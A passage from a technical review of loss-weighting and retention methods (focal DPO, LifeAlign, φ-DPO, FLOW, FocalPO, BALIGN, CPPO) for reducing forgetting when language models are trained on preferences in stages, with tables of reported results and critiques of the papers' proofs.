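|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| Focal loss | 4 | 1.59 | 0.72 |
| Focal loss | 13 | 1.43 | 1.16 |

Under the focal loss, the old pair recovers its weight late. Its margin keeps falling until about the fifteenth step, when it levels off near 1.43. Under DPO, it stops falling after four steps, at 1.67. At equal progress on the new pair, the old pair has lost 0.57 under the focal loss and 0.33 under DPO. It loses more under the focal loss because its weight stays low. Even when its margin has fallen from 2 to 1, its focal weight is 0.053, less than half its DPO weight at a margin of 2.

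The example is unfavourable to the focal loss in some respects. It has one mastered pair and one new pair that conflict strongly, whereas the argument for focal weighting concerns many mastered pairs whose updates disturb others. If the replayed pair's update damaged a third judgment, cutting the pair's weight from 0.119 to 0.005 would remove nearly all of that damage. The example's gradients are also fixed, and they conflict far more strongly than the average gradients in the Llama experiment. The example still shows that easing off on mastered pairs is a different aim from protecting them. When training on a new pair erodes a replayed one, the replayed pair needs weight before the model's confidence in it has fallen far, and the focal loss gives it less weight than DPO does at every confidence above 0.30.

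### The LifeAlign experiment

Li and colleagues tested the loss as one half of a system called LifeAlign. The other half edits each stage's finished update before adding it to the model. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with about 7 billion parameters, on six datasets in turn:

1. Capybara-Preferences, which tests how well a model follows instructions.
2. HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions.
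3. The harmlessness half of Anthropic's preference data.
4. The helpfulness half of the same data.
5. Safe-RLHF, another dataset about safe answers.
6. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

Each stage consisted of three passes of supervised training followed by three passes of preference training. The researchers then had the model write answers and measured their word overlap with reference answers using BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L. The language model DeepSeek-V3 also compared each answer with its reference and graded it from 1 to 10, following instructions specific to the dataset. All the scores are higher when answers resemble the references, and the supervised training directly targets that resemblance.

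The baselines cover the main families of methods against forgetting, plus plain sequential training, which has no protection against it. Experience replay (ER) draws 20% of each new task's training data from a buffer of 3,000 examples. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Gradient episodic memory (GEM) uses stored examples to constrain the direction of updates, and O-LoRA keeps each task's adapter orthogonal to earlier ones. L2P learns a pool of short prompts for a largely fixed model, and CPPO is a reinforcement-learning method that weights samples individually. The researchers also trained one model on all six tasks together and called it an upper bound.

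| Method | Backward transfer, judge score | Last performance, judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | −9.21 | 39.72 |
| L2P | +3.26 | 34.04 |
| O-LoRA | −18.28 | 48.66 |
| EWC | −11.82 | 46.15 |
| GEM | −10.47 | 45.15 |
| CPPO | −10.20 | 46.05 |
| ER | −6.66 | 49.11 |
| LifeAlign | +1.31 | 57.42 |
| All tasks together | – | 57.01 |

LifeAlign finished 8.3 points above replay, the next-best sequential method, and level with joint training on all the data. L2P had the lowest final score but the highest backward transfer, because it had learned little that it could forget. Li and colleagues report a final score of 39.72 for sequential training, but the six task scores they list average 44.5, so LifeAlign's lead over that baseline is about 13 points instead of 18. The other final scores agree with their task scores.

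LifeAlign had only a small advantage over replay (ER) on the oldest tasks, scoring 0.8 points higher on Capybara-Preferences and 1.7 points higher on HC3. The gap was 6.5 points on the harmlessness data, 14.7 on the helpfulness data, and 17.8 on Safe-RLHF. If the main benefit were protection that builds up as a judgment ages, we would expect the largest gains on the first datasets. EWC beat LifeAlign on both halves of the Anthropic data, despite its forgetting elsewhere.

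Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On Llama, LifeAlign's final score was 60.84 and replay's was 57.31, with backward transfer of +2.10 and −2.62. On Mistral, the final scores were nearly the same, at 60.08 and 59.42, and both methods showed some forgetting, with backward transfer of −1.74 and −3.51. The whole system's advantage over replay ranges from less than one point to more than eight, depending on the model. The advantage also held when the researchers changed the task order. With the order reversed, LifeAlign's backward transfer was +0.51 and replay's was −3.41.

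None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the focal loss, so the researchers also ran the Qwen model with each component switched on or off. The last column below shows the average of the six task scores, each measured at the end of that task's own stage, calculated from their figures as last performance minus five-sixths of backward transfer.

| Components | Backward transfer, judge | Last performance, judge | Backward transfer, BLEU-4 | Average at end of own stage, judge |
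|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −7.02 | 49.11 | −7.67 | 55.0 |
| Focal loss only | −4.47 | 51.83 | −3.68 | 55.6 |
| Update editing only | −0.01 | 55.63 | −1.39 | 55.6 |
| Both | +1.31 | 57.42 | +0.02 | 56.3 |

The focal loss alone removed about a third of the forgetting on the judge score and about half on BLEU-4. Editing the updates alone removed nearly all of the forgetting on the judge score. Adding the focal loss to update editing improved backward transfer by another 1.3 points and final performance by 1.8 points. The loss therefore helped in both settings, though it was the weaker of the two components. Scores at the end of each task's own stage were no lower with the focal loss than without it, which bears on whether slower learning explains the gain.

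These results are limited evidence about focal weighting. Li and colleagues present replay as part of their preference-training component, so the rows without the focal loss might also have lacked replay. However, the run with neither component ended at 49.11, the same as the ER baseline, which suggests that it did use replay, although its BLEU-4 score differed. If all four runs used replay, the second row measures the effect of the loss alone. Each entry is also a single figure with no range across repeated runs, so the smaller differences are hard to rely on.

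The other complication is the supervised training, which came first in every stage and used a learning rate of 0.0001, twenty times that of the preference training. The two losses have different gradients, so the ratio of learning rates doesn't give the ratio of parameter changes. Even so, much of the forgetting may have happened during supervised training, where the focal loss has no effect. That would make the ablation a harsh test of the focal loss and might help explain why the loss recovered so much less than the update editing did.

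### Focal weighting without replay

*φ-DPO* applies the focal factor to models that answer questions about images. The goal is fairness between large and small groups in the training data, for example when a science dataset has many questions on biology and few on grammar. Unlike LifeAlign, it uses no replay, and it re-anchors at every stage.

Its "retained" responses are correct answers from existing question-and-answer datasets, used as the preferred responses. To produce the "forgotten" ones, the researchers gave a language model each question and its correct answer and asked for a plausible but subtly flawed alternative. Five specialists spent about a month checking the results. Nobody compared the invented answers with the mistakes a model makes after real forgetting. All the pairs come from the current stage's own task, so they teach that task, and any pull towards earlier behaviour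 is indirect.

The full objective is the focal preference loss plus a supervised loss on the correct answer. The focal factor multiplies only the preference loss, so raising γ also shifts the balance towards supervised training. At the start of a stage, when all margins are zero, the preference loss has a weight of 0.5 at γ = 0 and 0.07 at γ = 5.

The researchers varied γ on a sequence of five domains: satellite images, medicine, driving, science and finance. They used adapters to train LLaVA-1.5, which has about 7 billion parameters.

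| γ | Preference weight at zero margin | Accuracy at end of own stage (%) | Backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 0.50 | 72.80 | −1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 72.79 | −1.07 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 73.38 | −0.77 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 74.29 | −0.37 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 73.21 | −1.29 |

Forgetting shrinks steadily up to γ = 2 and then returns almost to its original level. The steady decline makes pure noise a less likely explanation, though all the values lie within one percentage point. Accuracy on each task at the end of its own stage also rises by 1.5 points between γ = 0 and γ = 2, so the model did not forget less merely because it learned less.

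The preference term accounts for far more of the retention than the focal factor does. Ordinary adapter training without replay had a backward transfer of −14.97 on this benchmark. Knowledge distillation, which trains the new model to reproduce the previous model's output probabilities, reached −2.71. Standard DPO with the added supervised loss reached −1.33, and adding focal weighting improved this by another 0.96. The comparison with ordinary adapter training is uneven because the preference methods also had the specially made rejected answers. Changing β had a larger effect than changing γ. With γ at 2, backward transfer was −2.66 at β = 0.01 and −0.32 at β = 0.5, but the higher β lowered accuracy measured right after training on each task from 75.43% to 72.11%.

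*φ-DPO* used no replay, so every pair in the loss belonged to the current task, and the gains cannot have come from giving replayed pairs lower weights. Focal weighting could only have helped by stopping earlier on current pairs the model had already learned, by shifting weight from some current pairs to others, or by changing the balance with the supervised loss. The results therefore support the focal factor as a useful change to a training stage, but they don't test the claim that low weights are better for replayed judgments.

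The researchers also tested the loss with some of the preference data corrupted. With 15% noise, backward transfer fell from −0.37 to −1.33, the same as standard DPO's result on clean data. They describe performance as stable, and final accuracy fell only from 74.00% to 72.32%. But they report this test only for the focal loss, so it doesn't show whether the focal factor makes a model more or less robust to bad labels.

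### Problems in the theory of *φ-DPO*

The paper supports its method with three mathematical results, and each claims more than its proof delivers.

The trouble starts with the formula for the factor by which focal weighting multiplies the ordinary DPO gradient. It appears as

(1 − p)^(γ−1) [ (1 − p) + γp log p ]

The derivation above has a minus sign where the printed factor has a plus. At γ = 2 and p = 0.5, the correct factor is 0.60 and the printed one is −0.10. A negative factor would reverse the update and train the model towards the rejected response, and at γ = 2 the printed factor is negative whenever confidence exceeds about 0.285. The error probably affects only the text and not the experiments, because training software normally computes gradients from the loss itself.

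Another flaw in the formula for whole groups of pairs is that it multiplies a group's average focal factor by its average DPO gradient, when it should multiply the two for each pair and then average the products. The results differ because the factor and the gradient both depend on p and so vary together.

The paper uses that formula to argue that focal weighting makes training fair between groups. It compares the gradient from the actual, imbalanced data with the gradient from an ideal, balanced mixture, and proves that the difference approaches zero as γ goes to infinity. This result still holds after both corrections, but it holds because focal weighting drives every pair's gradient to zero, regardless of group. Lowering the learning rate to zero would close the gap in the same way. If 80% of the pairs belong to one group and 20% to another, with identical confidences and gradient lengths,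 the larger group has four times the influence of the smaller one at every finite γ.

A more modest version of the argument is sound. If the model learns the larger group first, its confidence on that group will be higher and the group's weight lower. If confidence is 0.9 on the 80% group and 0.5 on the 20% group, the large group's total weight under DPO is 0.8 times that of the small group. At γ = 2 it is about 0.04 times, which shifts influence heavily towards the small group. Whether this balances the groups depends on the confidence in each, and in this example DPO was already closer to equal influence. The researchers warn that a very large γ makes gradients vanish and limits learning.

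The remaining two results concern forgetting. They relate the DPO loss to the KL divergence between the previous model and the new one:

KL ≥ (log 2 − loss)² / C₁

KL ≤ C₂ · loss

C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. When a stage begins, the two models are identical, the divergence is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, so both statements hold. As the loss falls towards zero, the first statement requires the divergence to be at least 0.48/C₁ and the second requires it to approach zero, so the two cannot both hold with fixed constants.

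The appendix avoids an outright contradiction by assuming that the probabilities the two models assign to any response differ by at most a factor of M. This caps every margin at 2β log M, so the loss can never reach zero. But C₁ contains M³. In the training step where Kim and colleagues saw the average log-ratio rise by 109, M would have to be at least 6 × 10²³, and the first bound would be too close to zero to be informative.

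The proof of the second bound has a more basic error. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance, but the proof treats this lower bound as an upper bound. A valid upper bound exists when M is finite, but its constant depends on M, and it would link the divergence to the square root of the loss instead of the loss itself.

The proof also assumes that the responses in each pair come from a mixture of the old and new models. In the experiments, the preferred responses came from existing datasets and a separate language model wrote the rejected ones, so the distribution of responses did not depend on how far the trained model had moved from the old one.

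The first bound implies that a model must move away from its reference to bring the loss below its starting value. The paper instead reads it as a guarantee that a small loss keeps the new model close to the previous one, but a lower bound on the distance between two models can only show that they are apart. The small amount of forgetting the researchers measured may well be real, but these bounds don't explain it.

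### A test within a single stage

Focal weighting could make each stage of training less effective on its own. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried the standard focal factor with γ = 1 in ordinary, single-stage preference training, using chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On general chat benchmarks in which another language model judges the answers, the resulting models did worse than models trained with DPO.

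At γ = 1 the weight at zero margin is 0.42, so the change from DPO is milder than LifeAlign's. Liu and colleagues did not train in stages or measure forgetting. A factor that slightly weakens each stage could still be worthwhile if it preserved enough from earlier ones. But their result conflicts with the *φ-DPO* experiment, in which γ = 1 raised accuracy at the end of each task's own stage by 0.6 points.

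The training data may account for the difference. In *φ-DPO* the preferred response is a known correct answer, and people have checked that the rejected one is worse. In the FocalPO experiments, GPT-4 or a reward model chose between open-ended chat responses on which reasonable judges can disagree. The focal factor raises the relative weight of pairs with very low confidence in both kinds of data, but these pairs are more likely to be useful corrections in the *φ-DPO* data and doubtful labels in the FocalPO data.

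## The case for easing off on the hardest examples

Both DPO and the focal loss give the most weight to pairs on which the model does worst. Other researchers recommend the reverse. An example to which the model assigns a very low probability produces a large gradient, and fitting it may change parameters that older abilities depend on. Giving such examples less weight might keep the model closer to where it started.

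Much of the evidence comes from supervised training, which works through each example answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Every experiment below has only one stage of new training. The researchers measured changes in general abilities such as programming, or how well the model answered, but not whether it kept an earlier set of preferences. Bhandari and colleagues trained on preferences in sequence, but used the ordinary DPO loss.

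### Weights from the original model's losses

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, multiply the loss on each training example by

w = exp(−ℓ/τ)

Here ℓ is the original model's loss on that example and τ is the median of those losses across the new dataset. An example with zero loss has a weight of 1, one at the median has 0.37, and one at three times the median has 0.05. Sanyal and colleagues compute the weights once, before training. Their method, FLOW, needs no old data, which matters for open models whose developers release the parameters but not the training data.

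The formula solves a small optimization problem. If we chose weights that sum to 1 only to minimize the weighted average of the original losses, all the weight would go to the easiest example. Adding τ Σ w log w, which grows as the weights concentrate, spreads them out and gives the exponential formula, apart from a constant factor. Reversing the sign in the exponent gives the weighting of distributionally robust optimization, which concentrates on the hardest examples. Sanyal and colleagues expect that weighting to encourage forgetting.

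The loss for a single token is −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct token, so the weight equals p^(1/τ). Focal weighting uses a power of 1 − p instead.

Sanyal and colleagues analyse FLOW on linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The old task has one ideal set of parameters and the new task has another, with a gap e between them. The original model makes large errors only on inputs that point strongly along this gap, so the weights suppress the very examples with the most information about it. In the simplest version of the setting, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the fraction of the gap left after K steps is

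(1 − μ²)^K, where μ² = τ/(τ + 2|e|²)

If τ = |e|², each step closes a third of the remaining gap. Ordinary gradient descent, at the learning rate they consider comparable, closes all of it in one step. Stopping partway can help because a point between the two ideals may have a lower combined error than either. If a deviation of a given size along the gap adds the same error on both tasks, the halfway point has half the combined error of either ideal.

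However, the weights don't change where training ends. The new ideal fits every new example perfectly, whatever the weights, so FLOW eventually reaches it too and forgets as much as ordinary training does. In this simplest case, ordinary training with a learning rate of μ²/2 would follow the same path. When the inputs are correlated, FLOW's path bends away from the straight line between the two ideals but still ends at the new one. The theory therefore explains why FLOW forgets more slowly, and the benefit depends on when training stops.

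The language experiments used two small models, trained on 395,000 mathematics examples and tested on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Forgetting was measured with commonsense questions, the general-knowledge test MMLU and the programming test MBPP.

| Model and training | Commonsense | MMLU | MBPP | New task: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, before training | 57.23 | 49.59 | 28.40 | 24.49 |
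| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training | 55.07 | 45.59 | 16.80 | 63.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, FLOW | 57.59 | 49.31 | 26.80 | 62.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 54.48 | 54.34 | 38.00 | 26.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary training | 50.68 | 45.29 | 17.80 | 66.95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, FLOW | 54.30 | 51.86 | 36.00 | 65.58 |

FLOW kept most of the old abilities and nearly all of the gain in mathematics. But the comparison is flawed because FLOW's learning rate was half that of ordinary training on both models. The researchers had chosen the rate with the best GSM8K score for each method. Given the role of learning rates in the theory, some of FLOW's advantage may come from its lower rate.

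A baseline that penalizes distance from the original parameters used the same learning rate as FLOW. On Gemma, it scored 48.43 on MMLU, 24.80 on MBPP and 62.85 on GSM8K. FLOW's lead in programming was 2 points over this baseline, compared with 10 over ordinary training. Adding FLOW's weights to the penalty raised MMLU to 49.38 and MBPP to 26.60, but lowered GSM8K to 62.02. The weights seem to help, but by much less than a reader would infer from the table.

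### Tokens on which the model is sure of something else

A token can have a low probability because the model spreads probability across many tokens or because it concentrates probability on a different one. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, think tokens of the second kind, which they call confident conflicts, cause most of the damage in supervised training. In their example, the model gives "ball" a high probability where the training text has "truncated icosahedron".

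Their method multiplies each token's loss by

H/ln 20, where H = −Σ q log q

The sum runs over the model's 20 most probable next tokens, and q is the probability of each. H is the entropy, which measures how spread out these probabilities are. The weight is near 0 when one token has almost all the probability and 1 when all 20 are equally likely.

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01. If it gives 0.98 to one other token and 0.01 to a third, the weight is 0.04. If it instead gives 0.11 to each of nine other tokens, the weight is 0.74. The ordinary loss on the correct token is 4.6 in both cases, and a rule based only on that token's probability would treat the two cases the same.

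Diao and colleagues argue that confident conflicts produce very large gradients. In this example the difference is modest, at least at the network's output, where the gradient has length 1.39 for the conflict and 1.04 for the uncertain case. Most of the length in both cases comes from the low probability of the correct token. Their better evidence is an experiment that left out tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, which nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks.

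For the main test, they trained models on 19,000 mathematics problems with answers from a much larger model, and averaged the results of three runs. The results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are the most informative because it had the most to learn. The table includes two methods, TALR and DFT, that give less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics (new) | General tests (old) |
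|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 84.8 |
| Ordinary | 66.5 | 81.6 |
| FLOW | 65.4 | 82.4 |
| TALR | 59.5 | 79.9 |
| DFT | 55.3 | 80.7 |
| Entropy weighting | 65.5 | 83.7 |

Entropy weighting cut the loss in general performance from 3.2 points to 1.1 and reduced a 22.7-point gain in mathematics by one point. It cut the general loss from 4.6 points to 1.0 on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 6.0 to 3.9 on a 9-billion-parameter GLM model. Results were similar for medical questions and tool use, though ordinary training had improved those skills by only about a point. FLOW helped less here than in its own paper and recovered only a quarter of the 32-billion-parameter model's general loss.

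Entropy is also low on tokens that the model predicts confidently and correctly, so the entropy weight eases off on mastered tokens as well as on conflicts. This makes little difference because the ordinary gradient on mastered tokens is already small.

### FocalPO

At the start of a re-anchored stage, every pair has the same DPO loss, so applying FLOW's rule directly to these losses would give every pair the same weight. A preference method has to base its weights on either the model's confidence as it changes during training or the model's original ranking of the two responses.

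Liu and colleagues use the changing confidence. They start from evidence that DPO rarely corrects pairs the model ranks wrongly, even though it weights those pairs most heavily. Their FocalPO loss, designed for a single stage of preference training, is

loss = −p^γ log p

with γ = 0.05. They derived it by reversing the sign of the exponent in the focal factor and then approximating, because the direct version often produced invalid gradients. As with the focal loss, the product rule gives

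d(loss)/dr = −(1 − p) p^γ (1 + γ log p)

and the gradient weight is (1 − p) p^γ (1 + γ log p), which β multiplies as before.

| Confidence p | DPO | FocalPO (γ = 0.05) | Focal loss (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.710 | 1.102 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.466 | 0.298 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.003 |

FocalPO shifts the focus to pairs the model already ranks correctly, as Liu and colleagues say, but only in comparison with DPO. A pair at confidence 0.1 still has 7 times the weight of a pair at 0.9, compared with 9 times under DPO and 380 times under the focal loss. The weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2, not close to zero as they say, so a misranked pair's weight starts to fall only once its margin drops below that.

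Few pairs are likely to reach a margin of −2.2. In the Mistral-7B experiment, β was 0.01, so the model's log-probability preference for the right response would have to fall by 220 relative to the reference. For most pairs, FocalPO is therefore close to DPO with all the weights reduced by about 7%, a change that adaptive optimizers largely cancel.

FocalPO nevertheless beat DPO on both chat benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, its win rate, corrected for answer length, was 54.7% against DPO's 48.2% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 22.5% against 20.6% with Mistral. On Arena-Hard, it scored 34.6% against DPO's 33.1% with Llama, and 17.1% against 16.4% with Mistral. The 6.5-point gain with Llama on AlpacaEval 2 is surprising for such a small change in weights, and the paper doesn't report variation across repeated runs.

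Liu and colleagues found that focal weighting did worse than DPO, but their experiment also doesn't show whether it is better to emphasize hard pairs or easy ones. They compared a strong emphasis on hard pairs (γ = 1) with a very weak emphasis on easy ones (γ = 0.05).

The FocalPO paper also reports tests of general ability, though it treats these as largely separate from the aims of preference training. On Mistral, DPO lowered the MMLU score from 59.7 to 57.4 and the GSM8K score from 38.8 to 31.8, while FocalPO lowered them to 59.6 and 33.0. On Llama, FocalPO tied with DPO on MMLU but scored lower on GSM8K, at 72.6 against 75.4. FocalPO therefore doesn't consistently forget less than DPO, even within one stage of training.

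### Keeping some pairs and dropping the rest

Choosing a subset of the data amounts to giving every pair a weight of 0 or 1. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that DPO on half of the pairs, chosen to match the model's capacity, beat standard methods on three chat benchmarks. Wrong labels do not seem to be the main reason the hardest pairs are difficult, since flipping the labels of the hardest 40% helped only slightly. Larger models benefited from difficult pairs, so a pair that one model should skip may be useful to another. The study used a single training stage and measured the quality of answers, not forgetting.

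Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, chose pairs with forgetting in mind. The alignment tax is the general ability that a model loses when it learns human preferences. Their method, BALIGN, ranks pairs by a risk score and by default keeps the 5% with the lowest risk. It then trains on them with ordinary DPO, in one stage. The score adds up three properties of a pair:

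- **The reference margin** is the average log-probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, according to the original model. Large values in either direction raise the risk.
- **The difference in length** between the responses matters because DPO adds up log-probabilities over tokens. A much longer response can dominate the update without showing more about what people prefer.
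- **Word overlap** with general test material raises the risk because updates on similar text may affect the same parameters.

The researchers argue for easing off on hard examples because, when the original model strongly favours the rejected response, reversing its ranking requires a large change in the parameters. They also argue that when the model already strongly favours the preferred response, further training teaches it little but still moves the parameters. This is close to Li and colleagues' argument about mastered pairs.

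Their settings put more emphasis on the second argument. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a given margin adds three times as much risk when the model already ranks the pair correctly as when it ranks it wrongly. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ratio is almost six. The researchers chose these values because correctly ranked pairs had caused more forgetting in their experiments.

To test each property, they divided Anthropic's preference data into five equal groups by risk and trained a separate Llama model on each. When the pairs were sorted by reference margin, the groups lost 0.08, 0.37, 0.52, 0.84 and 3.48 points of general ability, from lowest to highest risk. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose by 3.3 to 4.0 points in the first four groups but by only 1.75 in the riskiest, so faster learning alone doesn't explain why that group forgot more. But a wrongly ranked pair needs a margin three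 times as large as a correctly ranked pair's to be equally risky, so the riskiest group probably consists mostly of pairs that the model already ranked correctly. If so, the result supports easing off on easy pairs more than it supports easing off on hard ones.

Contrary to the argument about shared parameters, word overlap didn't help identify pairs that made the model forget. Forgetting was about the same in the groups with the highest and lowest overlap (0.85 and 0.95 points). Overlap did help identify pairs that taught the model little, since the gain in preference accuracy fell from 3.80 points to 1.67 as overlap rose.

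The main experiment trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The most useful comparison in the harmlessness results for Llama is with a random 5% of the data.

| Pairs used, Llama on harmlessness | Loss of general ability (points) | Gain in preference accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Random selection already avoided most of the forgetting, presumably because the model trained on far less data. On Llama, the risk score improved learning much more than retention. On Qwen, it had a clearer effect on retention, with a loss of 0.13 points compared with 0.70 for random pairs.

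Kim, Lian and colleagues also tried the selection method from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, which removes difficult pairs. Training Llama on harmlessness with 5% of the data, selected this way, lowered its general ability by 5.41 points, the same drop as training on all the data. Removing hard pairs was evidently not enough to prevent forgetting in this case.

### The cost to the new task

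A method that gives hard examples little weight may preserve old abilities by failing to teach new ones. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) raises this objection to the supervised methods because many tasks depend on learning hard tokens. Its own method leaves the loss unchanged and adjusts only the learning rate.

The objection is especially serious for preferences. Suppose the first stage has left a model too quick to refuse. In the pairs that would correct this, the preferred response is a helpful answer to which the model assigns low probability, and the rejected response is a refusal to which it assigns high probability. These pairs are among the hardest in the new data, and they are also the reason for running the second stage.

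In the mathematics experiments, FLOW and entropy weighting both kept about 95% or more of the gain on the largest tasks. But the result depends heavily on how the weights are set. When Sanyal and colleagues weighted each token separately instead of each whole answer, Gemma's GSM8K score fell slightly, from 24.49 to 23.73, whereas weighting whole answers gave 62.55. Most token weights were close to 0 or 1. Many tokens are easy to predict, so the median token loss is probably very small, and dividing by it gives almost any token with a noticeable loss a weight near zero. If the median were 0.05, even a token with a probability of 0.5 would have a weight of about one in a million.

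In their image experiments, FLOW did worse relative to ordinary training when the new task was far from the old one. They took ResNet-50, a network trained to classify everyday images, and trained it further on several collections. Freezing the network and training only a final classifier indicates how well its existing features suit a new task. This gave 85.76% accuracy on dog breeds and 41.97% on car models. On dogs, FLOW reached 91.16%, slightly above ordinary training's 89.26%, but on cars it reached only 74.59%, against 89.94%. Ordinary training on cars also reduced accuracy on the old task to 0.21%, while FLOW kept it at 72.64%.

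Diao and colleagues ran into the same problem when they completely removed the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy. The model's mathematics score fell to 65.60, below its score of 68.3 before training, while the gradual entropy weight gave 69.27. The removed tokens included some the model already predicted correctly, but Diao and colleagues conclude that the conflicts among them are essential to learning the task.

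Learning less doesn't guarantee forgetting less, either. On Qwen2.5-32B, DFT produced only half the mathematics gain of ordinary training but caused a greater loss of general ability. With FLOW's token-level weights, Gemma learned no mathematics, yet its programming score fell from 28.40 to 22.00.

These new-task scores are reassuring mainly for training that adds a skill. Diao and colleagues warn that their method hinders training meant to replace something the model has learned, such as an outdated fact, and that it can preserve confident mistakes. A later preference stage may be meant to replace what an earlier stage taught. BALIGN did improve preference accuracy, but it started from general chat models, not from models that an earlier stage had just trained to prefer something else.

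### Combining the two prescriptions

The two prescriptions are compatible if training concentrates on examples of middling difficulty. *InfoSFT* (2026) does this in supervised training by giving the most weight to tokens on which the model has middling confidence. It reports a better balance between learning and forgetting in mathematics, code and reasoning. For preference pairs, a simple equivalent would multiply the DPO weight 1 − p by p, with this added factor held constant when computing the gradient. The weight would then be 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9.

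The focal loss and a rule that eases off on hard examples conflict over pairs with low confidence. Suppose a replayed pair's margin, measured against the original model, was 2 after stage 1 and has since fallen to −1. Its confidence p is now 0.27. The focal loss raises its weight from 0.005 to 0.77 so that the model can relearn it, which is what we want if the old preference is worth keeping. A rule that eases off on hard examples would keep the weight low. But we might want the model to learn a new pair with the same confidence gently, and neither rule can distinguish the two cases using p alone.

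The training program can tell replayed pairs from new ones because replayed pairs come from a separate store, so it could give replayed pairs more weight as their margins fall and give the hardest new pairs less. In the earlier example of two conflicting pairs, one step of DPO with replay lowered the old margin by 0.181 and raised the new one by 0.429. If we halve only the new pair's weight, the old margin falls by 0.031 and the new one rises by 0.179. The old margin then falls by 0.17 for each unit that the new margin rises, down from 0.42. Doubling the replayed pair's weight instead would give the same ratio, so using more replay would provide some of the same benefit.

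Easing off on the hard new pairs has a further benefit only if they damage old pairs more than the easy new pairs do for the same amount of learning. The experiments above compare final scores and gradient sizes, so they don't show whether this is true.

With re-anchoring, the two groups would also need different measures of difficulty. Every margin is zero at the start of the stage, so for new pairs the program would have to use the model's own ranking of the two responses at that point, as BALIGN does with the original model. For replayed pairs, the margin would be enough, since any fall below zero is damage from the current stage. If the new stage is supposed to reverse some old judgments, the developers would have to remove the pairs that express them from the replay store, or the extra weight would restore those judgments.

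## The case for a separate term that protects earlier behaviour

The weights in the last two sections all multiply a single loss, and no setting of them tells the model to keep an earlier behaviour while it learns a new one. Some researchers therefore add a retention term, a second part of the objective that penalizes departures from earlier behaviour, with a weight of its own:

total loss = learning loss + weight × retention penalty

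### Two weights for every response

*CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024), short for continual proximal policy optimization, applied an early version of this idea to human preferences. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach from which DPO derives. In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons. The language model then generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the better responses more likely. This last step usually uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO estimates each token's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than a second network had predicted, and multiplies it by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Its objective doesn't reward moving that ratio far from 1, which limits how much a single batch can change the model.

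For each sampled response, CPPO maximizes

α × (PPO objective) − β × (log P − log P_prev)² − c × (prediction error of the second network)

Here P is the response's probability under the model in training and P_prev is its probability under the model from the previous stage. The learning weight α controls how strongly the reward changes the model. The retention weight β, which is unrelated to the β in DPO, controls how strongly the penalty holds the response's probability at its earlier value. The penalty is zero when a stage begins and grows as the model drifts.

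Zhang, Lei and colleagues set the two weights by comparing each response's probability and reward with the batch averages. A value counts as high or low if it lies more than 0.85 standard deviations from the mean. This gives five types of response:

- **High-performance** responses have high probability and high reward. The model already does the right thing, so both weights go up.
- **Overfitting** responses have high probability and low reward. Training should make them rarer and the penalty would keep them common, so α goes up and β goes down.
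- **High-variance** responses have low probability and high reward. Training should make them more common and the penalty would keep them rare, so again α goes up and β goes down.
- **Noisy** responses have low probability and low reward. Learning from them may exploit flaws in the reward model, so both weights go down.
- **Normal** responses have at least one value in the middle range, and both weights stay at 1.

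In the heuristic version of CPPO, the weights α and β change linearly with distance from the mean. Let u be the response's probability minus the batch mean, divided by 0.85 standard deviations, and let v be the same quantity for the reward. The weight α depends on u, and β depends on v. A weight that goes up equals its variable, up to a maximum of 2.5. A weight that goes down equals 2 plus its variable, with a minimum of 0.5.

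Suppose the probabilities in a batch have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the rewards have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. (Real probabilities of whole responses are far smaller.)

| Type | Probability | Reward | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | 0.47 | 3.70 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Overfitting | 0.47 | 0.98 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| High-variance | 0.13 | 3.02 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
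| Noisy | 0.198 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Normal | 0.47 | 2.20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The high-variance row does not use the published formulas, which are the same as those for the overfitting type. The published formulas would make α at most −1 and β at least 3 for a rare, high-reward response, which is the opposite of the stated aim. Reversing the signs of u and v gives the values above.

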